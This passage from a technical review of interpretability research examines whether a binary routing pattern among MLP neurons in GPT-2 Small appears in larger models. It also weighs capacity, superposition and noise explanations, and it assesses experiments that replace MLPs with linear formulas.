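Even a thorough search may not find a close counterpart for a particular neuron. Gurnee and colleagues took five models with the GPT-2 Medium architecture, trained on the same data from different random starts, and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. They averaged each neuron's highest correlations in the four other models, then subtracted a baseline obtained by repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared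 with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same method to five GPT-2 Small models at successive points in training.

These models differed only in their random seeds, while Small, Medium and Large also differ in size. A search in the larger models should therefore look for a group of neurons with the same relationship to one another and to the nonlinear residual. Requiring an exact counterpart of N2123 would be too strict.

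### What the eight numbers pick out

The table compares Balogh's results for Layer 11 of Medium and Layer 35 of Large. "Level" is the number of neurons firing among the seven that have the same indices as Small's consensus neurons. The data for Medium stop at 3/7 and those for Large at 4/7, because almost no tokens reach higher levels.

| Level | Tokens, Medium | Tokens, Large | Neuron 2123 fires, Medium | Neuron 2123 fires, Large | Output length, Medium | Output length, Large |
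|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 116,024 | 115,182 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 25.6 | 40.8 |
| 1/7 | 70,100 | 67,693 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 25.3 | 43.7 |
| 2/7 | 12,312 | 14,941 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| 3/7 | 1,408 | 1,945 | 2.2% | 10.1% | 27.7 | 47.0 |
| 4/7 | – | 168 | – | 8.3% | – | 48.8 |

The seven neurons in Medium do not behave like consensus neurons, which fire by default. The seven consensus neurons in Small fire on 74.5% of tokens on average, while the seven in Medium fire on about 7.1%. I calculated the rate for Medium from the average number of the seven that fire on each token, (70,100 + 2 × 12,312 + 3 × 1,408) / 199,844 = 0.495, divided by seven.

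We can also check whether the seven neurons are coordinated. If they fire independently, each with probability p, exactly k of them fire on a share C(7, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ of tokens, where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of seven. The next table compares this prediction with the observed shares, using p = 7.1% for Medium and, from the same calculation, 7.4% for Large.

| Level | Medium, observed | Medium, if independent | Large, observed | Large, if independent |
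|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 58.0% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| 1/7 | 35.1% | 31.9% | 33.9% | 32.7% |
| 2/7 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 3/7 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In both models, the observed shares are close to what independent neurons would produce. The seven neurons in Medium probably have unequal firing rates, which could explain the remaining differences without coordination. For example, if one fired on 25% of tokens and the other six on about 4%, independence would predict 58.4%, 34.4%, 6.6% and 0.6%. In Small, by contrast, all seven consensus neurons are silent together hundreds of times more often than independence would predict.

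The results for Medium are therefore what we would expect from seven arbitrary neurons. They confirm that the index numbers do not carry over from Small to Medium, but we cannot infer from them whether another group of Medium's 4,096 neurons in that layer behaves like Small's eight.

The choice of layer is also a problem. Layer 11 is the last layer in Small but the twelfth of 24 in Medium. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in another model of the same architecture tends to lie at a similar depth, which suggests that position in the network matters. Balogh found no consensus neurons in the middle layers of Small, so it would not be surprising if a proper search found none in the middle of Medium either. He later predicted that deeper models would have the pattern in their final layer, which is Layer 23 in Medium, but the preprint gives no data for that layer.

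### The gradient in Large runs the other way

For Large, Balogh did use the final layer. He describes the result as a mild gradient, far weaker than the one in Small. But it also runs in the opposite direction. N2123 in Small fires less often as more consensus neurons fire, whereas the firing rate of neuron 2123 in Large rises from 1.6% at 0/7 to 10.1% at 3/7. The dip to 8.3% at 4/7 means little because that rate comes from about 14 firings among 168 tokens.

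The two models also differ in the length of the MLP's output, which falls in Small as the consensus level rises but increases from 40.8 to 48.8 in Large. In Large, the neuron that supposedly marks exceptions fires more often when the supposed consensus is stronger, which is the opposite of what an exception neuron should do. A weaker version of Small's pattern would show smaller decreases in both measures.

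This reversal is not evidence of a different routing scheme in Large. Arbitrary neurons often have weak associations, for example because they respond to some of the same words. In Balogh's control experiment on Small, the best of 1,000 random sets of eight neurons had a gradient of 53.5 points. The comparison is rough because those sets contained neurons that fire much more often, but it makes a difference of 8.5 points between arbitrary neurons unremarkable.

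The results for the two larger models therefore don't support ranking the effect as strong in Small, mild in Large and absent in Medium. That order would not follow model size anyway, since Medium is between the other two. A capacity effect should weaken steadily with width, but these numbers can neither confirm nor contradict that trend.

### The correlations above 0.98

The main text also mentions Layer 11 of Large, which has no table in the appendix. Balogh writes that the "top neurons" there correlate with one another above 0.98, which he calls near-degenerate, and he cites this as a second sign that the pattern does not replicate.

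The remark is hard to interpret because the preprint does not specify how many neurons he compared, how he ranked them, or whether he correlated their outputs or their on/off states. If "top" means most closely related to the nonlinear residual, he must have at least partly searched this layer, although the appendix leaves full rediscovery to future work. Layer 11 is also the twelfth of 36 layers in Large, so it corresponds even less well to Small's final layer than the layer he tested in Medium.

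High correlations between neurons would not rule out binary routing. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh reports overlaps of 0.91 to 0.998 between the five "Core" neurons in Small when N2123 is active, and takes this as evidence of an organized exception handler. He measures overlap as the share of tokens on which both neurons fire, out of those on which at least one does. Two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens would overlap by about 0.90, so the lower end of his range barely exceeds this baseline, though the upper end is well above it. Although overlap and correlation are different measures, treating near-identical behavior as structure in Small and as missing structure in Large requires further argument.

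The correlations might also come from a few extreme tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a sequence, and most of the neurons with the largest weights in their GPT-2 Medium model were of this kind. If two neurons were unrelated on ordinary tokens, but on the first token of every 1,024-token sequence both produced an output more than about 220 times the standard deviation of their ordinary outputs, their correlation would exceed 0.98. This is only a guess about Large, but recalculating the correlations without the first token of each sequence would test it.

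### Width, depth and total size grow together

Suppose Balogh had run a proper search and found a clear pattern in Small, a weaker one in Medium and none in Large. The capacity hypothesis would still be only one possible explanation, because the three models differ in several ways.

Hidden width, model width, number of layers and total size (124, 345 and 774 million parameters) all increase from Small to Medium to Large. The number of attention heads also rises, from 12 to 16 to 20, according to the GPT-2 settings in *package kaun*, an OCaml code library. These quantities all put the models in the same order, so any steady trend across the three would fit each of them equally well.

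Depth is a particularly plausible alternative explanation. With 36 layers instead of 12, the model can spread its corrections over more MLPs, so each one might have less to do. A pattern that marks tokens that need a large correction could then fade even if the width stayed the same. The wider, possibly less crowded residual stream is another possible explanation.

Only the ratio of hidden width to model width stays the same, at four. If this ratio is what limits an MLP, the comparison does not vary capacity. Adding GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, would not help, because its hidden width of 6,400 is also four times its model width of 1,600.

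The opposite outcome, in which a proper search finds an equally clear pattern in all three models, would be somewhat more informative. It would count against the idea that 3,072 neurons are too few and 5,120 are enough, but it would not rule out a limit at some larger width.

### What a fair rerun would involve

A fair comparison would run the same search on every layer of Small, Medium and Large. Each search would repeat all the steps that produced the eight neurons in Small, starting with a new linear fit. Balogh has already made such fits for many MLPs in the two larger models, in his separate work on replacing MLPs with linear formulas.

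The search should not be limited to groups of seven consensus neurons and one exception neuron. Those numbers describe GPT-2 Small, and a wider MLP might divide the same work among twenty consensus neurons and four exception neurons. A better search would try several group sizes, fixed in advance, and compare how well each group's on/off states identify the tokens with the longest residuals. The firing threshold and the treatment of negative outputs also need to be the same throughout, because Balogh's results for GPT-2 Small changed so much when he changed the definition of firing between his two preprints.

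The neurons must be chosen on different tokens from those used to measure the pattern. Otherwise, chance differences will make the chosen neurons seem to fit the pattern better than they do, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. Large, with 5,120 neurons in each of its 36 layers, has far more candidates than Small. Each article should fall entirely on one side of the split, because neighboring tokens share context and resemble one another. Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes a similar split for its polynomial fits but not for its choice of neurons.

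The same search also needs null tests, where there is nothing to find. One would shuffle the residual lengths among tokens before choosing the neurons, to show how steep a gradient ordinary associations between neurons produce. Another would repeat the search on untrained versions of all three models, choosing new neurons each time. A third could use the random mixing from Gurnee and colleagues to test whether the pattern belongs to individual neurons or appears just as clearly in arbitrary combinations of them. These combinations have no natural off state, so the experimenter would have to choose a threshold at which each one fires as often as a real neuron.

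A search that finds nothing is convincing only if it can find the pattern where we know it exists. An automatic search that Balogh ran for *Darkness Visible* failed this test. He applied it to all twelve layers of Small, including Layer 11, where he had already identified the exception handler. The largest overlap between any two neurons the search selected in that layer was 0.123. In the exception handler, the largest overlap is 0.998, and four pairs are above 0.5. Finding nothing in Medium with this search would therefore be weak evidence that the pattern is absent there.

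The rerun should also include several copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random seeds, such as the five that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because Balogh's results for Small all come from one set of weights. If only three of the five copies showed the pattern, its absence from a single Medium model could easily be due to the seed. If all five showed it, the seed would be a much less likely explanation.

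Research on entropy neurons, which include N2123, shows that this kind of rediscovery can work. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by properties of their weights, without using index numbers from another model. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and on models from other families with up to 7 billion parameters, with broadly consistent results. Normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In one of the GPT-2 Medium copies, Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron at index 945 in Layer 23, the final layer, but its index would be different in OpenAI's own Medium.

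At least one property of N2123 therefore recurs in larger models, although neither group tested whether entropy neurons there fire when a set of consensus neurons stops firing. These entropy neurons would be sensible first candidates. Since an experimenter selects them using only the weights, they could be chosen without looking at the nonlinear residual and then tested to see whether they track it.

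### Whether anyone has run it

Neither of Balogh's preprints on the switching pattern reports such a rerun, and no other group appears to have published one. *Darkness Visible*, posted a month after the first comparison, calls his claim about deeper models "predicted but untested". Any unreported attempt would most likely be in the preprints' code repositories.

Balogh's comparison does not yet show that binary routing is absent from Medium or Large. The pattern may exist in neurons with other index numbers, involve more neurons, or be missing. Limited capacity therefore loses the main observation that made it seem a natural explanation, but this does not support the organizational account. The case for an effect of width has to come from theory and from other models.

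## How width should affect switching in theory

The best support for the capacity hypothesis comes from approximation theory, which studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A network with more neurons can approximate a curve in smaller steps. Balogh argues only informally that a narrow MLP lacks the width for smoother solutions, but a small example makes the argument precise.

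### Fitting a curve with straight pieces

Suppose a network of ReLU neurons has to compute x² for inputs between 0 and 1. Each neuron outputs zero up to its threshold and then rises in a straight line, so the sum of the neurons is a chain of straight pieces. The following network has n neurons and produces n pieces of equal length, each of which meets the curve at both ends:

f(x) = (1/n) · ReLU(x) + (2/n) · [ReLU(x − 1/n) + ReLU(x − 2/n) + … + ReLU(x − (n − 1)/n)]

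The first neuron gives the function a slope of 1/n. Every later neuron adds 2/n to the slope once x passes its threshold. Between neighboring joints a and b, the straight piece lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest halfway between the joints, where it equals 1/(4n²).

- With n = 4, the slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slope jumps by 0.5 at each joint, and the largest error is 1/64, or about 0.016.
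- With n = 16, the slopes rise from 0.0625 to 1.9375 in jumps of 0.125, and the largest error is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

Using four times as many neurons therefore reduces the jumps to a quarter and the error to a sixteenth. GELU smooths the joints, but a GELU network still needs more neurons to fit a more detailed curve.

An MLP in GPT-2 has hundreds of input directions rather than one. If GPT-2 Small had to fit a separate curve along each of its 768 dimensions and divided its 3,072 neurons equally among them, each curve would get four neurons. Medium and Large would also get four per curve, so all three models would have the same error of 1/64. Small would need 12,288 neurons to give each curve n = 16 neurons. Real MLPs don't divide their neurons this way, and a computation that depends on only a few directions could benefit from the extra neurons in Large.

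### Why smaller steps do not make neurons less binary

The example also shows a gap in the argument. Widening the network makes the sum smoother by adding more switches, but each switch stays as sharp as before. Both networks have a neuron with a threshold of 0.5, and it fires on the same inputs in each. Only its contribution to the slope changes, falling from 0.5 to 0.125 in the wider network.

The neurons are also equally coordinated at both widths. A neuron with a threshold of 0.75 never fires unless all the neurons with lower thresholds fire too. But the number of neurons firing can take only four values in the narrow network, compared with 16 in the wide one. Approximation theory therefore supports the prediction that groups of neurons in a wider MLP should shift from nearly linear to highly nonlinear processing in more steps, with neurons switching at more finely spaced points, but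 this doesn't imply that any single neuron will switch less sharply.

How binary a single GELU neuron is depends on how its inputs are spread around its threshold. Most of GELU's bend lies between −2 and 2. Outside that range, the output is within 0.05 of either zero or the input itself. If a neuron's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the share that falls in the bend depends on their standard deviation:

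- 95% for a standard deviation of 1
- 38% for a standard deviation of 4
- 8% for a standard deviation of 20

The mean also affects how many inputs fall in the bend. With a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, only about 2% do, and the neuron is almost always clearly off. None of these calculations depends on how many other neurons the MLP has.

Model width affects the spread of a neuron's input, at least before training. The input is a weighted sum of d numbers, where d is the model width. If the numbers have a variance of 1 and the weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.02 · √d. That is 0.55 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.72 for GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280. At either size, the inputs to untrained neurons would fall almost entirely in the bend, so any sharp switching would have to come from training.

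Hidden width could still affect switching indirectly through weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. The size of a ReLU neuron's bend depends on the product of its input and output weights. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. In the x² example, the product is 2/n for every neuron after the first, so both weights would be √(2/n), which is 0.71 for n = 4 and 0.35 for n = 16. In a GELU network, smaller input weights would keep more inputs inside the bend, so the neurons of a wider MLP would be less binary.

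Balogh does not make this argument, but it may be the most plausible link between hidden width and the sharpness of single neurons. The effect would be modest across the GPT-2 models. Going from 3,072 to 5,120 neurons would shrink the input weights by about 23%, but only if the larger MLP used its extra neurons to divide the same bends more finely. It might instead use them to compute something new.

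### Boundaries between regions

Balogh builds on a theorem that extends the chain of straight pieces to many dimensions. In *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk proved that networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, compute continuous piecewise-affine splines, which means they divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and apply one linear formula, plus a constant, in each.

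In a single ReLU MLP, each region corresponds to one pattern of firing and silent neurons. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that fires and a 0 for every neuron that doesn't. Within a region D stays fixed, and the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out · D · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Each neuron contributes one flat boundary, and crossing it changes one entry of D. More neurons create more boundaries and usually many more regions. For example, four straight lines can divide a plane into at most 11 regions, and 16 lines into at most 137.

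Balogh accepts the theorem and asks how the boundaries affect tokens in real text. They might produce gradual variation or act as decisions that send tokens to very different formulas. His organizational account is based on the second possibility.

How abruptly the formula changes depends on where the boundaries lie relative to the tokens. If the boundaries of the seven consensus neurons and N2123 were close together, a small change in the input would flip all eight neurons and switch the token to a very different formula. The formula would change in stages if the boundaries were far apart. In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that only 28% of tokens have all seven consensus neurons firing or all seven silent. Most tokens therefore lie between the boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries are fairly far apart.

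The spline theorem allows both arrangements at every width and holds for untrained networks, so it doesn't favor either explanation of binary routing. It applies only approximately to GPT-2, because GELU bends gradually and has no exact boundaries.

### Too few neurons for too many features

The theory of superposition leads to a prediction that conflicts with the capacity hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If a layer has fewer neurons than useful features, some neurons have to represent several features. A neuron with one clear role, like Balogh's exception neuron, should then be harder to find in a narrow MLP than in a wide one.

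Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this shortage in very small networks. Their basic model compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features, and its transpose Wᵀ reconstructs them. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, with a larger weight on more important features.

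The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the network stores only the difference between the features.

- If the features are 0.8 and 0, the network stores 0.8 and restores 0.8 and 0, which is correct.
- If they are 0.8 and 0.5, it stores 0.3 and restores 0.3 and 0, so both values are wrong.

The second case is rare when features are sparse, meaning usually zero. If two independent features are each nonzero on 1% of inputs, both are nonzero on only 0.01%. The network then represents an extra feature with very little added error. When Elhage and colleagues made features dense, the model kept only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the least important. As they made features sparser, the model represented more of them. It switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension.

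The compressed layer in this model has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can do this for only 20 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were dense, but to many when each feature was nonzero on only one input in a thousand.

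Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity in this experiment and kept the number of neurons fixed. To predict the effect of width, we can use a formula from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the vector of weights from feature i to the neurons, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with feature i, and 1/2 for each feature in the two-feature example. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of neurons. In the solution with the lowest loss, the most important features get a capacity of 1, less important ones share what remains, and the least important may get none.

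Suppose there are N features and D neurons, and one feature is V times as important as each of the others. If the features are very sparse, the important one gets a full dimension when V is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1). Scherlis and colleagues illustrated their model with six features and three neurons, where this threshold is 2.5. The same formula gives 5 with two neurons and 1.25 with five. Fewer features therefore get a full dimension in a narrower layer.

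A feature could still keep its own neuron in a narrow MLP if it were important enough. It is hard to argue that N2123's feature is that important, since removing the neuron from GPT-2 Small barely changes perplexity.

One weakness of the prediction is that it assumes a wider MLP runs out of useful features to add. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the model learns. If the same is true of language models, a wider MLP will have as many features per dimension as a narrow one.

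A feature can also have a full dimension to itself without having a dedicated neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that neurons can respond to several features even when the features don't overlap at all. This happens when the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron directions, so a neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove a shortage of dimensions.

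The experiments in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggest that weight decay, like width, affects the degree of superposition, so a fair comparison across widths would require the same training settings for every model.

### How a shortage of neurons can produce an on/off code

A neuron that serves several features can still switch sharply. The model of Scherlis and colleagues can't be used to study switching, because its neurons square their inputs and have no off range. Other toy models suggest that a shortage of neurons can produce on/off patterns along with neurons that serve several features.

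Theoretical results give reasons to expect neurons to be scarce. Shi and colleagues report that, for some families of yes/no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute many logical ANDs, describes the gap between storage and computation as exponential. It concludes that models probably face strong pressure to compress their computations into as few neurons as possible. The residual stream might then have room for many more features than the MLP can compute.

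Elhage and colleagues saw a simple on/off code in a network with ten features and five ReLU neurons. At moderate sparsity, the three most important features each got their own neuron. The next three shared the remaining two neurons in a kind of binary code, where one feature activated the first neuron, another activated the second, and the third activated both. When the features were very sparse, each corresponded to its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

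Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) give a more detailed example in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were nonzero at a time. In the trained network, each input had a "codeword" of five to seven neurons that fired when the input was positive, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords.

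The input weights fell into two separate groups. Weights from an input to the neurons in its codeword averaged 0.34, while the rest averaged −0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced all the input weights with two values, one for each group, and the output weights with a scaled approximate inverse of the input weights. This raised the loss by only about 13%. They also transferred the activity for one input to the neurons in another input's codeword. The largest output always belonged to the second input, so the choice of neurons determined which input the network computed.

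This is the best theoretical evidence for part of the capacity hypothesis, since a network with too few neurons learned an on/off code. The code also resembles the binary routing of continuous signals that Balogh describes in MLPs, because the strength of firing still varies with the input. But the code distinguishes between inputs, whereas Balogh's pattern separates tokens that need a lot of nonlinear processing from those that need little.

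With 100 neurons, the network could solve the task exactly by assigning one neuron to each input. Every neuron would still be silent for negative inputs and active for positive ones, so the experiment doesn't show that switching becomes smoother with more neurons. The neurons would fire less often, though. Each input is positive 1% of the time, so a neuron that belongs to 11 codewords fires strongly on about 10% of examples, while a dedicated neuron fires on 1%. By this reasoning, neurons in wider MLPs should fire less often and have clearer roles, which can be tested by measuring real models.

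The on/off code also depended on the training loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained it by penalizing the fourth power of each error, and other exponents above 2 gave similar results. With the usual squared error, the network computed the correct outputs for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. Language models are trained with neither loss, so it is unclear which solution their MLPs would learn.

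Results from toy models can be misleading. In an earlier version of the task, a network also seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to a flaw in the setup. A noisy connection around the MLP mixed other inputs into the target for each output, and the network's better performance depended on this mixture. Once they removed the mixture, the network did no better than one that computed 50 functions and ignored the others.

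### The argument from noise

The organizational account needs a reason for on/off signals that doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons. Balogh speculates that such signals withstand the noise in a crowded residual stream.

Superposition creates noise. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so a neuron that reads one feature also picks up a small disturbance from every other active feature. These disturbances partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the total interference from k active features as roughly √(k/d).

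Suppose 50 features are active and a neuron detects whether one feature is 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the noise is normally distributed, it pushes the signal across the threshold about 2.5% of the time. In GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 dimensions, the standard deviation falls to 0.20 and the error rate to about 0.6%.

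The d in this formula is the model width. Hidden width doesn't appear because Li and colleagues count only the dimensions of the stored vector and give every decision its own neuron. The noise argument therefore predicts that adding neurons to an MLP won't change how sharply it needs to switch, as long as the residual stream stays the same. The capacity hypothesis, however, is about hidden width. Even a larger model width wouldn't necessarily reduce the noise. If Large had 83 active features where Small had 50, the noise would be the same in both.

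Interference also occurs in trained language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. In this model, the token "IN" has a strong direct connection to "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection seems to be a by-product of squeezing many connections through a small residual stream.

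But most such by-products do little damage. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, a 1% increase in perplexity. If most interference does so little harm, the pressure to switch sharply may be weak.

Even where noise matters, it is a clearer reason for a threshold than for an on/off output. Shi and colleagues discuss two sparse features that share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU reading recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear reading misses at least half of the variation in each. But the ReLU's output is still graded above the threshold, so this result supports nonlinear reading in general.

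A GELU neuron also suppresses noise in its input only when it is clearly off; when it is clearly on, the noise passes through. A signal with two stable levels therefore takes at least two neurons. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for inputs above 1. A wider MLP has room for more of these pairs, so by the noise argument, signals might even become sharper with more hidden neurons.

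The noise argument also does not explain why on/off signals should be clearest in the last MLP, though it is a possible reason for such signals in general. Protection from noise is most useful when a signal passes through many stages, because each stage can otherwise add to the error. Yet Balogh found the fullest pattern in the last MLP and no consensus neurons in the middle layers, where several later layers could benefit from a clean signal.

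### Predictions for different widths

The table compares the predictions for models that differ only in MLP hidden width. The superposition row shows what else a shortage of neurons should do, and is not a separate explanation of binary routing. The last column assumes that training continues after pruning. Without further training, the surviving neurons would fire on the same tokens as before, because removing neurons from one MLP doesn't change the inputs to the rest of the neurons in that MLP.

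The clearest disagreement is about narrower MLPs, where the capacity hypothesis predicts a sharper division between tokens and superposition theory predicts that neurons with a single clear role will be harder to find. Both could be right, because a group of neurons can divide tokens sharply even if each neuron also has other roles. An experiment would therefore have to measure the sharpness of the division separately from the clarity of each neuron's role.

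| Account | Narrower MLPs | Wider MLPs | Wide MLPs after pruning and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity hypothesis | Sharper division, with fewer and larger steps | More gradual division, with more and smaller steps | Sharp division returns |
| Superposition theory | More features per neuron, so a clear exception neuron is harder to find | Clearer roles if useful features are limited in number, otherwise little change | Surviving neurons take on more features |
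| Organizational account, based on noise | Equally sharp division | Equally sharp division, possibly shared among more neurons | Equally sharp division |
| Last-layer account | Pattern stays in the final MLP | Pattern stays in the final MLP | Pattern stays in the final MLP |

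## What larger models show about nonlinearity and neuron firing

The predictions about width apply to models that differ only in width. Researchers have published measurements on MLPs with up to 27,648 neurons, nine times as many as in GPT-2 Small, but those models also differ in depth, training data and activation function. The studies below measure how much of an MLP's computation a linear function can reproduce and how few neurons a model needs for a given token. None of them searches for consensus neurons.

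### Replacing an MLP with a linear formula

The six models in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* have 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Four of them come from Pythia, a family of openly released research models. For each layer he tested, Balogh fitted a linear formula to the MLP on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, much as he does to find the nonlinear residual. He then replaced only that MLP with the formula and measured perplexity on other text.

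The table shows how much the replacement raised perplexity. The hidden widths are four times the model widths in the preprint.

| Model | Layers (tested) | Hidden width | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 (23) | 4,096 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 (36) | 5,120 | Layer 5, +0.38% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 (5) | 3,072 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +117.9% |
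| Pythia-410M | 24 (6) | 4,096 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 (6) | 8,192 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 (32) | 10,240 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513.2% |

The preprint makes these results sound more regular than they are. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement degrades performance by less than 4%, but in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the smallest degradation among the layers he tested was about twice that. He also describes replacing the first layer as catastrophic at every model size, yet in GPT-2 Large it degrades performance by 1.77%.

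The increase in loss when a linear function replaces an MLP measures how much the model's loss depends on that MLP's nonlinearity, whatever form the nonlinearity takes. A small increase is therefore not evidence against binary routing, because an MLP that switches sharply may have little influence on the prediction. The capacity hypothesis predicts that a wider MLP will divide tokens more gradually, but a gradual function can still be far from linear, as x² is.

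### Depth explains the costs better than width

Within the Pythia family, Balogh reports that the median drop in performance from replacing a layer shrinks steadily as models get larger. The smallest drop in each model doesn't follow this order. Pythia-1B's is more than twice as large as Pythia-410M's, even though Pythia-1B has twice as many neurons per MLP. Pythia-1B also has fewer layers, 16 instead of 24.

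If we sort the models by depth instead, the smallest penalty falls at every step within each family. In Pythia, it is 8.6% with 12 layers, 7.4% with 16, 3.1% with 24 and 1.9% with 32. In GPT-2, it is 1.6% with 24 layers and 0.38% with 36. This is only suggestive, because Balogh tested five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models and may have missed layers with smaller penalties.

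Depth plausibly matters because, with more layers, each MLP may contribute a smaller share of the residual stream, and more MLPs can compensate afterwards for the linear formula's error. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100, the MLP adds a vector of length 5, and the formula gets a part of length 2 wrong. Later layers then read an input that is off by only 2%, even though the formula missed a large part of the MLP's output.

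Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the same total degradation were spread over 36 layers instead of 24, the degradation per layer would fall by a third, but the smallest degradation from any one layer fell by about three quarters from GPT-2 Medium to Large. Architecture or training data also matters. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M have the same depth, model width and hidden width, yet the smallest degradation from any one layer is 1.6% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.1% in Pythia-410M. Balogh suspects the difference arises because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs the MLP after attention, but he did not test this separately.

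### A gate that chooses between the MLP and the formula

Balogh's next experiment is closer to the question of routing. He trained a small classifier, the gate, to decide for each token whether to use the full MLP or the linear formula. To get training labels, he calculated how much the formula increased the loss at each position:

δ = loss with the formula − loss with the full MLP

Tokens with a δ at or below the median count as "linear OK", and the rest count as needing the MLP. The simplest version of the gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with one weight per dimension plus a constant, for a total of 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium.

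In GPT-2 Medium, the gate predicted the labels poorly. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random token that needs the MLP above a random token that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The gate scored 0.536 in Layer 1, 0.579 in Layer 12 and 0.609 in Layer 23. In each of these layers, Balogh also sorted the MLP inputs of 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters. No cluster consisted mainly of tokens that need the MLP or mainly of tokens that don't.

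This counts against a clean form of routing. If the residual stream clearly separated tokens that need nonlinear processing from tokens that don't, either method should have found some of that separation. But both tests define that need by the loss, while *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* defines it by the length of the nonlinear residual. These measures can differ for the same token because the loss depends on which token comes next.

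Suppose the model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each with the linear formula, and 0.7 and 0.3 with the full MLP. If the next token is "cat", δ is 0.34 and the token counts as needing the MLP. If the next token is "dog", δ is −0.51 and the token counts as "linear OK", even though the input and the nonlinear residual are the same. A gate receives only the input, so it can't reliably predict such a label. Comparing the two predicted distributions without using the actual next token would remove this noise.

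Splitting tokens at the median δ makes the AUC even harder to interpret. In Layer 12, the median δ is only 0.003, while the top 5% of tokens have a δ of 0.45 or more, so most of the labels depend on tiny differences. The top 5% make up a tenth of the tokens labeled as needing the MLP. A gate that identified them perfectly and guessed on all other tokens would therefore have an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An AUC between 0.54 and 0.61 is thus compatible with excellent detection of the tokens that the exception neuron in GPT-2 Small is supposed to mark.

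The clusters could also miss a boundary between two kinds of token. Balogh reduced the inputs to the 50 directions in which they vary most, which kept between 37% and 61% of the variance. The boundary could lie in the directions he discarded, or it could cut through every cluster. He didn't examine individual neurons in these models.

Even in GPT-2 Small, where Balogh used the residual itself, the separation was modest. A decision tree with three levels of yes/no questions about individual neurons distinguished the two kinds of token with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The results for GPT-2 Medium look worse, but they can't be compared directly because the measures differ.

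### What the gate saves

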